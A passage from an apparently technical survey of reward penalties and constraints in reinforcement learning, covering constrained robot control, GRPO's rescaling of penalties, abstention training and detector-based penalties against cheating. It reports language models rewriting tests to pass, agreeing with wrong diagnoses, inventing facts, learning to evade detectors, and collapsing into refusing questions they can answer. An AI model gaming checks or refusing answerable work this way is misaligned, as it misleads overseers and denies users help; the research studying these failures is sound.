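Below the limit, the penalty becomes negative and acts as a bonus of at most α. With α = 0.5, a policy half a unit inside the limit gets a bonus of 0.32, and going further inside adds at most 0.18. For the delivery robot with a budget of one scuff per trip, the bonus removes the tie between mixtures of routes but leaves some of the budget unused. At a penalty weight of 2, the robot's best policy averages 0.65 scuffs and 6.65 points, instead of 1 scuff and 7 points.

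Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with other constrained methods, using a cost limit of 25. On robots with a speed limit, IP3O with α = 0.5 stayed within the cost limit and earned higher returns than the other methods that did. Two methods earned more on some robots but exceeded the limit. On navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, IP3O with α = 0.1 earned good returns but often exceeded the limit. On a third set of tasks, with α = 1, it performed best on cost but earned slightly lower returns. The designer still has to choose a trade-off by hand, partly by setting α.

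*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of the agent's reward. Separate networks predict the future cost of each action. Another network, the regulator, uses that prediction to set factors between 0 and 1, which scale down the action before the robot carries it out. The regulator is trained with penalties for both predicted cost and factors close to zero, since otherwise it would stop the robot. If cost shrinks in proportion to the action and the two penalties have equal weight, an action with a predicted cost of 4 runs at a quarter of its strength.

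The experiments tested the regulator on five simulated robots with a speed limit, a cost budget of zero and three runs each. Compared with earlier methods, it cut the total cost during training by a factor of up to 126 on Walker2d and 64 on Ant. Its return, compared with that of one of the strongest earlier methods, was 11 percent lower on Ant, 2 percent higher on HalfCheetah and 90 percent higher on Humanoid. In some of the other comparisons, the underlying learning algorithm also differed, which may account for part of the gain.

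The regulator assumes that weaker actions are safer. That suits a speed limit, but a car heading for a wall needs to brake hard.

### The cleaning robot with a penalty of 2

The cleaning robot is a case where we can work out the right multiplier exactly. Its sensor counted dirt under a rug as clean floor, and Osei defined the cost so that the rise in the count always equals deliveries plus cost. Subtracting λ times the cost from both sides gives

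rise − λ × cost = deliveries − (λ − 1) × cost.

The table shows what each load of dirt adds to this total.

| What happens to the load | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot covers it, or still holds it at the end | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the multiplier is below 1, a robot that has no time for another delivery still gains points by laying a rug. If it is 1, the total equals the number of deliveries, so hiding dirt scores the same as ignoring it. Hiding dirt loses points only if the multiplier is above 1.

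This arithmetic leaves out discounting, but Osei trained the robot with a discount factor of 0.95. The robot loses points for a rug immediately, but the penalty for an undelivered load arrives on the last step. If the robot picks up a load 14 or more steps before the end, a penalty of 2 is discounted to less than the point it gained. The multiplier would have to exceed 7.4 to outweigh a pickup on the first of the 40 steps. The network's input also doesn't include the step number, so the robot can't tell when the penalty is close.

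The penalised robot delivered two of the four loads and finished the episode carrying a third, while the unpenalised one delivered none. Osei nevertheless says the new policy abandoned no loads, and attributes the shortfall to the robot moving back and forth near the edge of the grid. The weak late penalty may also have contributed.

The penalty's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine because the unpenalised robot trained for 500 episodes and the penalised one for 800. The penalised robot also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. Osei describes these demonstrations only as part of the penalised method. However, the table of settings covers both robots and doesn't restrict the demonstrations to one of them, so it isn't certain that the unpenalised robot trained without them.

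The demonstrations clearly mattered. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them, and deliveries fell back towards the unpenalised level even though the penalty was still in place. A penalty can remove the incentive to hide dirt, but it doesn't help a robot find the long sequence of moves that ends at the bin. To separate the effects of the penalty and the demonstrations, Osei would need to train robots with and without each, for equal lengths of time.

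The result also comes from one floor plan and one final episode per robot, and the reported counts are inconsistent. Osei says both robots started at 20 and finished at 23, but lists a rise of only 2 for the unpenalised robot. The experiment is best read as an illustration of the identity, which holds on any floor plan with these rules.

### Screening experiences before learning from them

Osei had to know the tricks in advance to write the cost. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to catch tricks that nobody has listed. Their method starts from a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. From these the agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and estimates of future reward. It then checks new experiences in four steps:

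1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the agent accepts the experience and learns from it as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs both copies in a simulation and scores them with its current reward model and estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode.

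In one test, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but a faulty square gives it 5 points for each press, and repeated presses drive the box down. An agent that learns from those points will soon prefer the square. The copy of the agent trained on them does, and it scores badly on a reward model that covers only moving the box up.

If the scores are always within e points of the true returns, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2e. This guarantee depends on how accurate the reward model and the estimates are.

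Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards, while the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Screening made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

A simpler method, which trained the agent on the frozen reward model and ignored the observed rewards, did nearly as well. It matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in a task where crossing a certain square is wrong whether or not a supervisor is watching, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. Much of the protection therefore comes from having clean data at the start, and screening matters most where the reward model has errors.

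Keeping the suspect experiences and attaching a large penalty to them worked less well than discarding them. The test copies also learned to avoid the trick from the penalised experiences, so the comparison no longer showed the effect of learning from a new instance of it.

Another test checked whether a limit on drift from a safe reference policy could have worked instead. The limit subtracts a penalty equal to the distance from the reference policy times a multiplier. Suppose the reference policy earns 10 points of proxy reward, a legitimate improvement earns 14 at a distance of 2, and a hack earns 30 at a distance of 5. The improvement beats the reference policy only if the multiplier is below 2, and it beats the hack only if the multiplier is above 5.3, so no multiplier makes the improvement score highest. In the four grid worlds, the number of runs with a suitable multiplier ranged from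 none to all ten, depending on the task and the distance measure. In one of the worlds, no run had one. Laidlaw and colleagues' good results with such a limit may therefore depend on having a reference policy that is already close to the best policy that does not hack the reward.

Screening has weak points. When Opryshko and colleagues drew ten supervisors on the grid instead of one, a purely visual change, the method caught fewer hacks because the reward model had not been trained on such images. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only with a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes. It would also fail on CoastRunners if the clean data included points for hitting targets, because the reward model would learn that targets are valuable and give the higher score to the copy that circled the lagoon.

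## Experiments with language models: how training changes the size of a penalty

A penalty changes a policy only through the training algorithm, and many algorithms rescale rewards before learning from them. With one widely used method for training language models, penalties of 1 and 9 for a wrong answer can therefore have the same effect.

### Group-relative training

That method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe it as the dominant way to fine-tune language models without a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt instead:

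1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. This gives the answer's advantage.
5. It makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with bigger changes for bigger advantages.

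If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Six are "I don't know", which scores 0, and two are wrong.

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Wrong answer minus average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
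| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of "I don't know" | 0.58 | 0.58 |

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that this happens in every group with only two different rewards. Let g be the gap between the two rewards and ρ the share of answers that earn the higher one. The higher reward is (1 − ρ)g above the average, the lower one is ρg below it, and the standard deviation is g√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing gives advantages of

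√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The gap g cancels, so only the proportions matter. More generally, *ViRA* (2026) states that multiplying all of a group's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the advantages unchanged. Rescaling every reward in a task by the same factor is harmless, but GRPO rescales each question's rewards separately, which changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

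When a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages still partly reflect the size of the penalty. If two of the eight answers are right, two are wrong and four are "I don't know", raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0 to 0.49. The advantage of a wrong answer falls only from −1.41 to −1.72.

The loss can also change how confident a model must be before training encourages it to answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, consider a model that refuses so often that a group contains at most one real answer. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, as if the penalty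 were 1. With an actual penalty of 9, an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right has an expected score of −3 but a positive average advantage.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

The t/(1 − t) penalty makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to follow any threshold. They drew a random t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

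He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes became even rarer as training went on. The model therefore received almost no signal that a wrong answer cost more at one threshold than at another. Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

- It subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
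- It multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ. Without the division, questions with high thresholds would dominate training, since the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. When b is 1, the penalty never exceeds 1. The reward for a right answer shrinks by the same factor, so answering still pays only above t.
- It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 0.9, right and wrong answers score 1 and −9 at the start, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end.

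They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Across eight tests, as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The threshold hardly affected models trained with Wu and colleagues' method, with a fixed penalty of 1 or with no penalty. RLEC also reduced ability only slightly. At a threshold of 0, the model got 57.4 percent of all questions right, compared with 58.2 percent for the model trained with no penalty.

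When He and colleagues restored the division, the abstention rates for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became nearly identical again. The rates also became nearly identical without the division when they kept b at 1 throughout. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. The best policy is the same for every value of b, so a designer can't tell from the best policy alone whether training will find it.

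The trained model still fell short of high targets, with 81 percent accuracy at a threshold of 90 percent. It did worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, where it could answer only about 5 percent correctly. Its accuracy there averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, almost the same gap as with no penalty. Its average score was also below zero, so it would have done better by refusing every question.

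Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports little difference between versions of GRPO in short training runs on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. He et al. cite other work in which the division made training more stable or efficient. A designer can also keep the division and restore the intended size afterwards, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does by applying its multiplier to the advantages rather than the rewards.

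### Models that learn to refuse everything

Even when training preserves the penalty's size, a model can learn to refuse questions it knows how to answer. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that together can cause this:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model's decisions are linked, so learning to refuse one question makes it more likely to refuse others.
- "I don't know" is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

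Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, and a model is 95 percent accurate on half its questions and 5 percent accurate on the rest. On average, answering earns 0.5 points per question on the easy half and loses 8.5 on the hard half. The best policy answers only the easy questions. But answering everything loses an average of 4 points per question, so the first updates may make the model less likely to answer in general, including on the easy half.

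The easy questions could pull the model back, but it has to answer them to learn that doing so is rewarded, and it answers less often as it gets closer to refusing everything. The usual KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't prevent this either. If a is the chance that the model answers, both the effect of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty contain the factor a(1 − a), which shrinks towards zero as answers become rare. For a starting model that answers 88 percent of questions, the KL penalty's pull, before applying its multiplier, is about 0.5 when the trained model answers half of them and about 0.001 when it answers one in 10,000. Meanwhile the average reward rises from −4 towards 0, which looks like progress.

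Che and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median chance of answering fell from almost 100 percent to below 1 percent within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it still knew the material. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at almost 100 percent. The training method in these runs doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the drop.

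In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusing within ten updates and recovered after about 6,000 more. These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they required the model's first token to commit it to either answering or refusing.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a similar "abstention trap" with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most of the groups from which the model could learn when to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always had the higher advantage in them. In the runs with the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning because the rewards within each group were identical.

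KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether the group contains a right answer. If it does, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, and if it doesn't, abstaining scores 1. The first stage of training applies this rule to half the questions. On the other half, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so that the model keeps attempting answers. The second stage applies KARL's rule to every question. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions.

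| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Compared with the fixed rewards, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones. It is therefore better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. A designer with a threshold of 0.9 would prefer the model trained with the fixed rewards, which refuses more.

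### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The second column shows this threshold.

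| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite, 2 billion parameters: right / wrong / refused | Qwen, 4 billion parameters: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Each question had four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. At −0.5, abstaining was therefore never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Before training, Granite got 46.8 percent of the questions right and Qwen 67.5 percent. At those accuracies, answering everything was worse than refusing everything for Granite in the last two rows, but not for Qwen in any row. That fits the first condition for collapse, although the test had only about 100 questions.

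The effect of a reward also depends on the starting model. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. When Jha and colleagues taught it before GRPO to abstain on questions it had got wrong, the same reward led it to abstain on 81 percent of the problems.

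*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in an agent that searches Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.05, so abstaining should earn more on average only when the chance of a right answer is below 5 percent. Yet the agent abstained on 99.9 percent of the questions, whereas an agent trained with no reward for abstaining got 49 percent right. Abstaining is much easier to learn than a search with several steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards probably added to the problem, because it gives a gap of 0.05 between abstentions and wrong answers the same effect as a gap of 1.

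When the agent first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches, it refused only 24 percent of questions even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues then set the abstention reward for each question according to how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly, and lowered the reward when the agent refused too often. At their best setting, the agent was right on 66 percent of the questions it answered, up from 56 percent with no reward for abstaining. The share of all questions it got right fell only from 55 to 53 percent.

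### Scoring a stated confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence is below it. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term gives the best average score when c equals the real chance of being right. The model can't stop this signal by refusing, because it has to report a confidence every time.

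The first term stops the model from gaming the second. Without it, a model that is 30 percent likely to be right and reports this honestly scores 0.79 on average, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 scores 1. With α = 2, the honest model scores 1.39 on average and the other still scores 1. For any α above 1, a more accurate model with honest confidence always scores higher.

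With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80 percent of questions after thresholding, up from 47 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A small added classifier computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't test confidence that a model states in words. Wu and colleagues had already trained stated confidence, using a reward that differs only by a constant from the one above with α = 1. On hard mathematics problems, withholding low-confidence answers improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by a larger factor for their small model than for GPT-5.

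It is unclear whether training a model to state its confidence works better than training it directly to refuse. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, an earlier method that trains a model to state its confidence. At 4 billion parameters, RLEC came closer to its accuracy targets but had a lower overall score. At 30 billion, it did better on both. RLCR's model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, whereas RLEC's responded to thresholds that differed by 0.01. But RLEC's model must answer again for each new threshold, while one stated confidence works for all of them.

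### Why some fixed penalties work

Other researchers have used a fixed penalty to reduce errors without making the model refuse every question. The best-known example is TruthRL, a 2025 method with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced TruthRL on 656 questions and improved it slightly by raising the advantage of abstaining when most attempts at a question failed and lowering it when most succeeded. Making the same change to the reward instead reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, because it shifted the advantages of every other answer in the group.

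Che and colleagues give two explanations for these successes. First, both methods use a penalty of 1, which is also the penalty that GRPO effectively applies when answers are rare, so the effective penalty matches the intended one. Second, the training questions may have been easy enough that answering them all didn't lose points. RLEC's model may have kept answering for a similar reason, since many of its training questions had low stated thresholds, including about one in ten with a threshold of 0.

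The second explanation can't cover every case. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and a Qwen model were each right on fewer than half of the NaturalQuestions before training, so answering everything would have lost points at a penalty of 1. After training with the fixed rewards, Llama refused 54 percent of the questions and the Qwen model 83 percent. Collapse is therefore possible but not certain when answering everything loses points. To detect it, a developer should track how often the model refuses questions that it answers correctly when forced to, because the average reward rises whether or not the model collapses.

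### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often add together rewards for correctness, format and length before GRPO normalises the total. The division can then give a small reward too much influence. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would see next. The bonuses totalled at most 0.1 points per episode. But when all four attempts at a task failed, their rewards differed almost entirely because of the bonus, and the division made those differences as large as the ones between success and failure normally are. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help, but removing only the division restored normal performance.

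Summing can also hide differences between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −1 and 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second answer now meets both goals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The second answer's advantage is then 1 for meeting one goal and 2 for meeting both. Finally, the method divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which preserves their proportions.

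Liu and colleagues' method still loses some differences between answers. In one of their examples, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. They say their method gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel exactly.

They compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
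|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division helped RLEC and Wang's agents, but here the model never learned the format, possibly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division to equalise them, correctness would have dominated.

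Separate normalisation matters more when a multiplier changes during training, as it does with a constraint. Girgis and colleagues show that if the program normalises the sum, the effective weight on a cost is its multiplier times the cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If the reward and the cost vary independently and by equal amounts, raising the multiplier from 1 to 9 raises the cost's effective weight only from 0.71 to 0.99, while the reward's falls from 0.71 to 0.11. With several constraints, tightening one also lowers the effective weights on the others. In a grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, Girgis and colleagues kept to the limits more closely by normalising each part separately.

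They acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. It erases the size of each separate penalty, so the designer has to express severity through the weights. The effective penalty for a violation also depends on how common the violation is. With the same weight, it is about 1.5 times as large when one answer in eight contains the violation as when four do.

Even then, reward weights may not control what the model learns first. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Early in training, it learned to keep answers short, which made fewer of them correct. Halving the weight on length had little effect on how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1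 to 57.7 percent, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. After that change, lowering the weight on length steadily loosened the model's adherence to the limit, as the designer would expect.

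## Experiments with language models: penalties and constraints against cheating

The grader can penalise a wrong answer because it fails the test, but a successful cheat passes just as a correct solution does. Penalising cheats therefore requires a separate detector, which may miss some of them and flag some honest work.

### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* begins with the easiest case, a detector that never makes a mistake. In its arithmetic task, the model can cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test. The researchers trained eight open models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and no penalty for cheating. Only two started cheating, while the other six got better at the real task.

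Many developers first train a model to imitate a stronger one, so the researchers added that stage. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and those answers passed too, so about 1.2 percent of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats.

The models still hardly cheated after imitating these examples, but several started during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, did so on more than 96 percent of problems in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell, so they had stopped solving problems they used to solve. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model never started cheating, and two smaller models cheated on less than 20 percent of problems.

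The share of bad examples also mattered. In a further test on three small models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and had 5, 10 or 20 percent of them show cheating. Cheating developed more slowly at 5 percent than at the higher shares.

The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. A monitoring model checked Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to HumanEval, a standard coding test. Among the solutions that passed the tests shown to Qwen, the monitor classed 3 percent as cheats before this training and 38 percent afterwards.

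### Why a cheat can fade while it still pays

The researchers then tried to stop Qwen2.5-7B from cheating. A correct solution earned 1 point, a failure earned 0, and a cheat that the detector caught earned 1 − p, where p was a fixed penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A detected cheat therefore still earned more than a failure. Even so, cheating fell below 20 percent with all three penalties, and larger penalties reduced it more.

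*Countdown-Code* gives no reason for this, but the way GRPO compares answers suggests one. A cheat becomes more likely only if it scores above its group's average, and that average includes correct solutions as well as failures. Here are two groups of eight answers with a penalty of 0.5:

| | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, 1 point each | 4 | 2 |
| Cheats, 0.5 points each | 2 | 2 |
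| Failures, 0 points each | 2 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Advantage of a cheat | −0.30 | 0.30 |

In general, if a share h of the group is correct and a share w fails, a cheat's reward minus the average is

(1 − p)w − ph.

This is negative when h/(h + w), the success rate of honest attempts, is above 1 − p. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 discourage cheating once honest attempts succeed more than 75, 50 and 25 percent of the time, respectively. This is the break-even rule from the theory section when cheating is always detected. When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data, the same model learned to solve about 78 percent of problems, so it could pass even the 75 percent threshold for the smallest penalty.

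The policy with the highest expected reward still solves the problems it can and cheats on the rest, because even a detected cheat gets a higher reward than a failure. Training apparently did not reach this policy, perhaps because updates that discourage cheating on easy problems also discourage it on hard ones. A developer who wants to remove the incentive to cheat entirely needs a penalty above 1.

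The penalty also has to take effect before cheating becomes universal, because no penalty has any effect in a group with only cheats. In a group with only cheats and correct solutions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty.

### Filtering the examples or forbidding the cheat

Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best in *Countdown-Code*. The model then went through the same reinforcement learning with no penalty, yet it almost never cheated and had the highest true reward of any version.

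Telling the model not to touch the test reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but it also damaged the model's ability to do the task. A strictly worded instruction reduced the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it at about 0.4. With the penalties, it recovered and kept rising.

Filtering requires someone to check every example for correctness once, while a penalty requires a detector that runs on every answer throughout training. In this task the detector can simply compare files, because every cheat changes a file. The penalties also reduced cheating outside the task they applied to. As the penalty increased, the share of cheats among passing HumanEval solutions fell from 38 to 15 percent.

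### Weak and strong penalties with an unreliable detector

Most tasks don't have an exact detector for cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested what happens when the detector makes mistakes. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems, giving it 3 points for passing every test and half a point for code that compiles. A loophole let the model replace the tests with its own. They ran each experiment ten times. Without a detector, cheats came to outnumber correct solutions in every run.

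One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model acting as a judge. When Wong and colleagues subtracted 3 points from every answer a detector flagged, most runs still ended in cheating.

The size of the penalty explains much of this. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 percent of the time when cheating began to spread, so a cheat gained an average of 65 percent of 3 points, or 1.95. The table uses the earlier rule for detectors with false alarms and each detector's error rates before training.

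| Detector | Cheats caught | Other answers flagged | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.95 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |

A penalty of 3 points is slightly too small for the judge and much too small for the probe. Wong and colleagues also tested penalties of 1.5 and 6 points with the probe. At 1.5 points, cheating would increase the model's reward even if the probe caught every cheat, and light penalties did not reduce cheating. A penalty of 6 points is large enough in theory, and heavier penalties did suppress cheating more effectively. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, so a penalty that is large enough at the start may later become too small.

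They also compared a fixed penalty for each flagged answer with one that rose with the detector's suspicion score. The second resembles a proportional penalty, but it scales with how likely the answer is to be a cheat, not with how much harm the cheat does. An honest solution therefore also loses points whenever its suspicion score is above zero. If the maximum penalty is 6 and an honest, correct solution gets a suspicion score of 0.5, the 3-point penalty cancels the 3 points for solving the problem.

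This combination of a high weight and a sliding scale caused the most damage. In 40 percent of its runs, the model stopped producing correct solutions but did not take up the original cheat either. Early in these runs, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, which left little incentive to solve anything. Such collapses were otherwise rare, and the whole project had 12 in 670 training runs.

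A gentler option is to leave flagged answers out of the update. When the judge did the flagging, this made no difference. Even when Wong and colleagues removed cheats using exact labels, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests. The discarded cheats were not penalized, so nothing counteracted this.

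In Opryshko and colleagues' simulated worlds, discarding suspect experiences worked better than penalising them. Their method judged an experience by how learning from it would change the agent's behaviour, so it could in principle reject a near-cheat that an exact label would miss. This might explain why the two results differ, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

Wong and colleagues reduced cheating without a detector by replacing some hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. The share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100 to 60 percent, and when cheating appeared, it came about 70 steps later on average. Without a penalty, cheating still scores at least as well as an honest attempt, but its advantage is smaller when honest attempts usually succeed. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems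 made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay cheating.

Wong and colleagues applied these findings to two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could earn more by inventing facts. They used easier prompts, flagged answers more readily and, for the biographies, chose a stronger judge. With a judge as the detector, sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the model stopped inventing facts. The probe worked well on the medical task but helped only slightly with the biographies. These results come from one small model, and the researchers knew in advance what each loophole was.

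### Penalties written during training

In open-ended tasks, nobody may know in advance what to penalise. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize that adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

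reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed patterns in the answer.

A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled answers contains the pattern it targets. The training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a half-point penalty keeps its size relative to the reward model's score.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps as a counsellor and, separately, as a short-story writer. They used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. The table gives the benchmark scores at the best point in training and at the end.

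| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties lowered the final reward-model scores but improved quality. In counselling, the biggest gain by far was in a rating of whether replies sounded natural and free of stock phrases, as one would expect from a method that looks for repeated patterns. The ratings for clinical skill and ethical conduct rose much less.

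These penalties are not proportional to harm. The penalty for opening with "Okay" is half a point, the same as for a fault in the content of the advice, even though a single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm. Counting faults in each answer can't capture the problem, which is that most replies begin this way. In a version with longer conversations, the penalty for each pattern was half a point per conversation, however many replies contained it, like the flat penalty per episode in the theory section.

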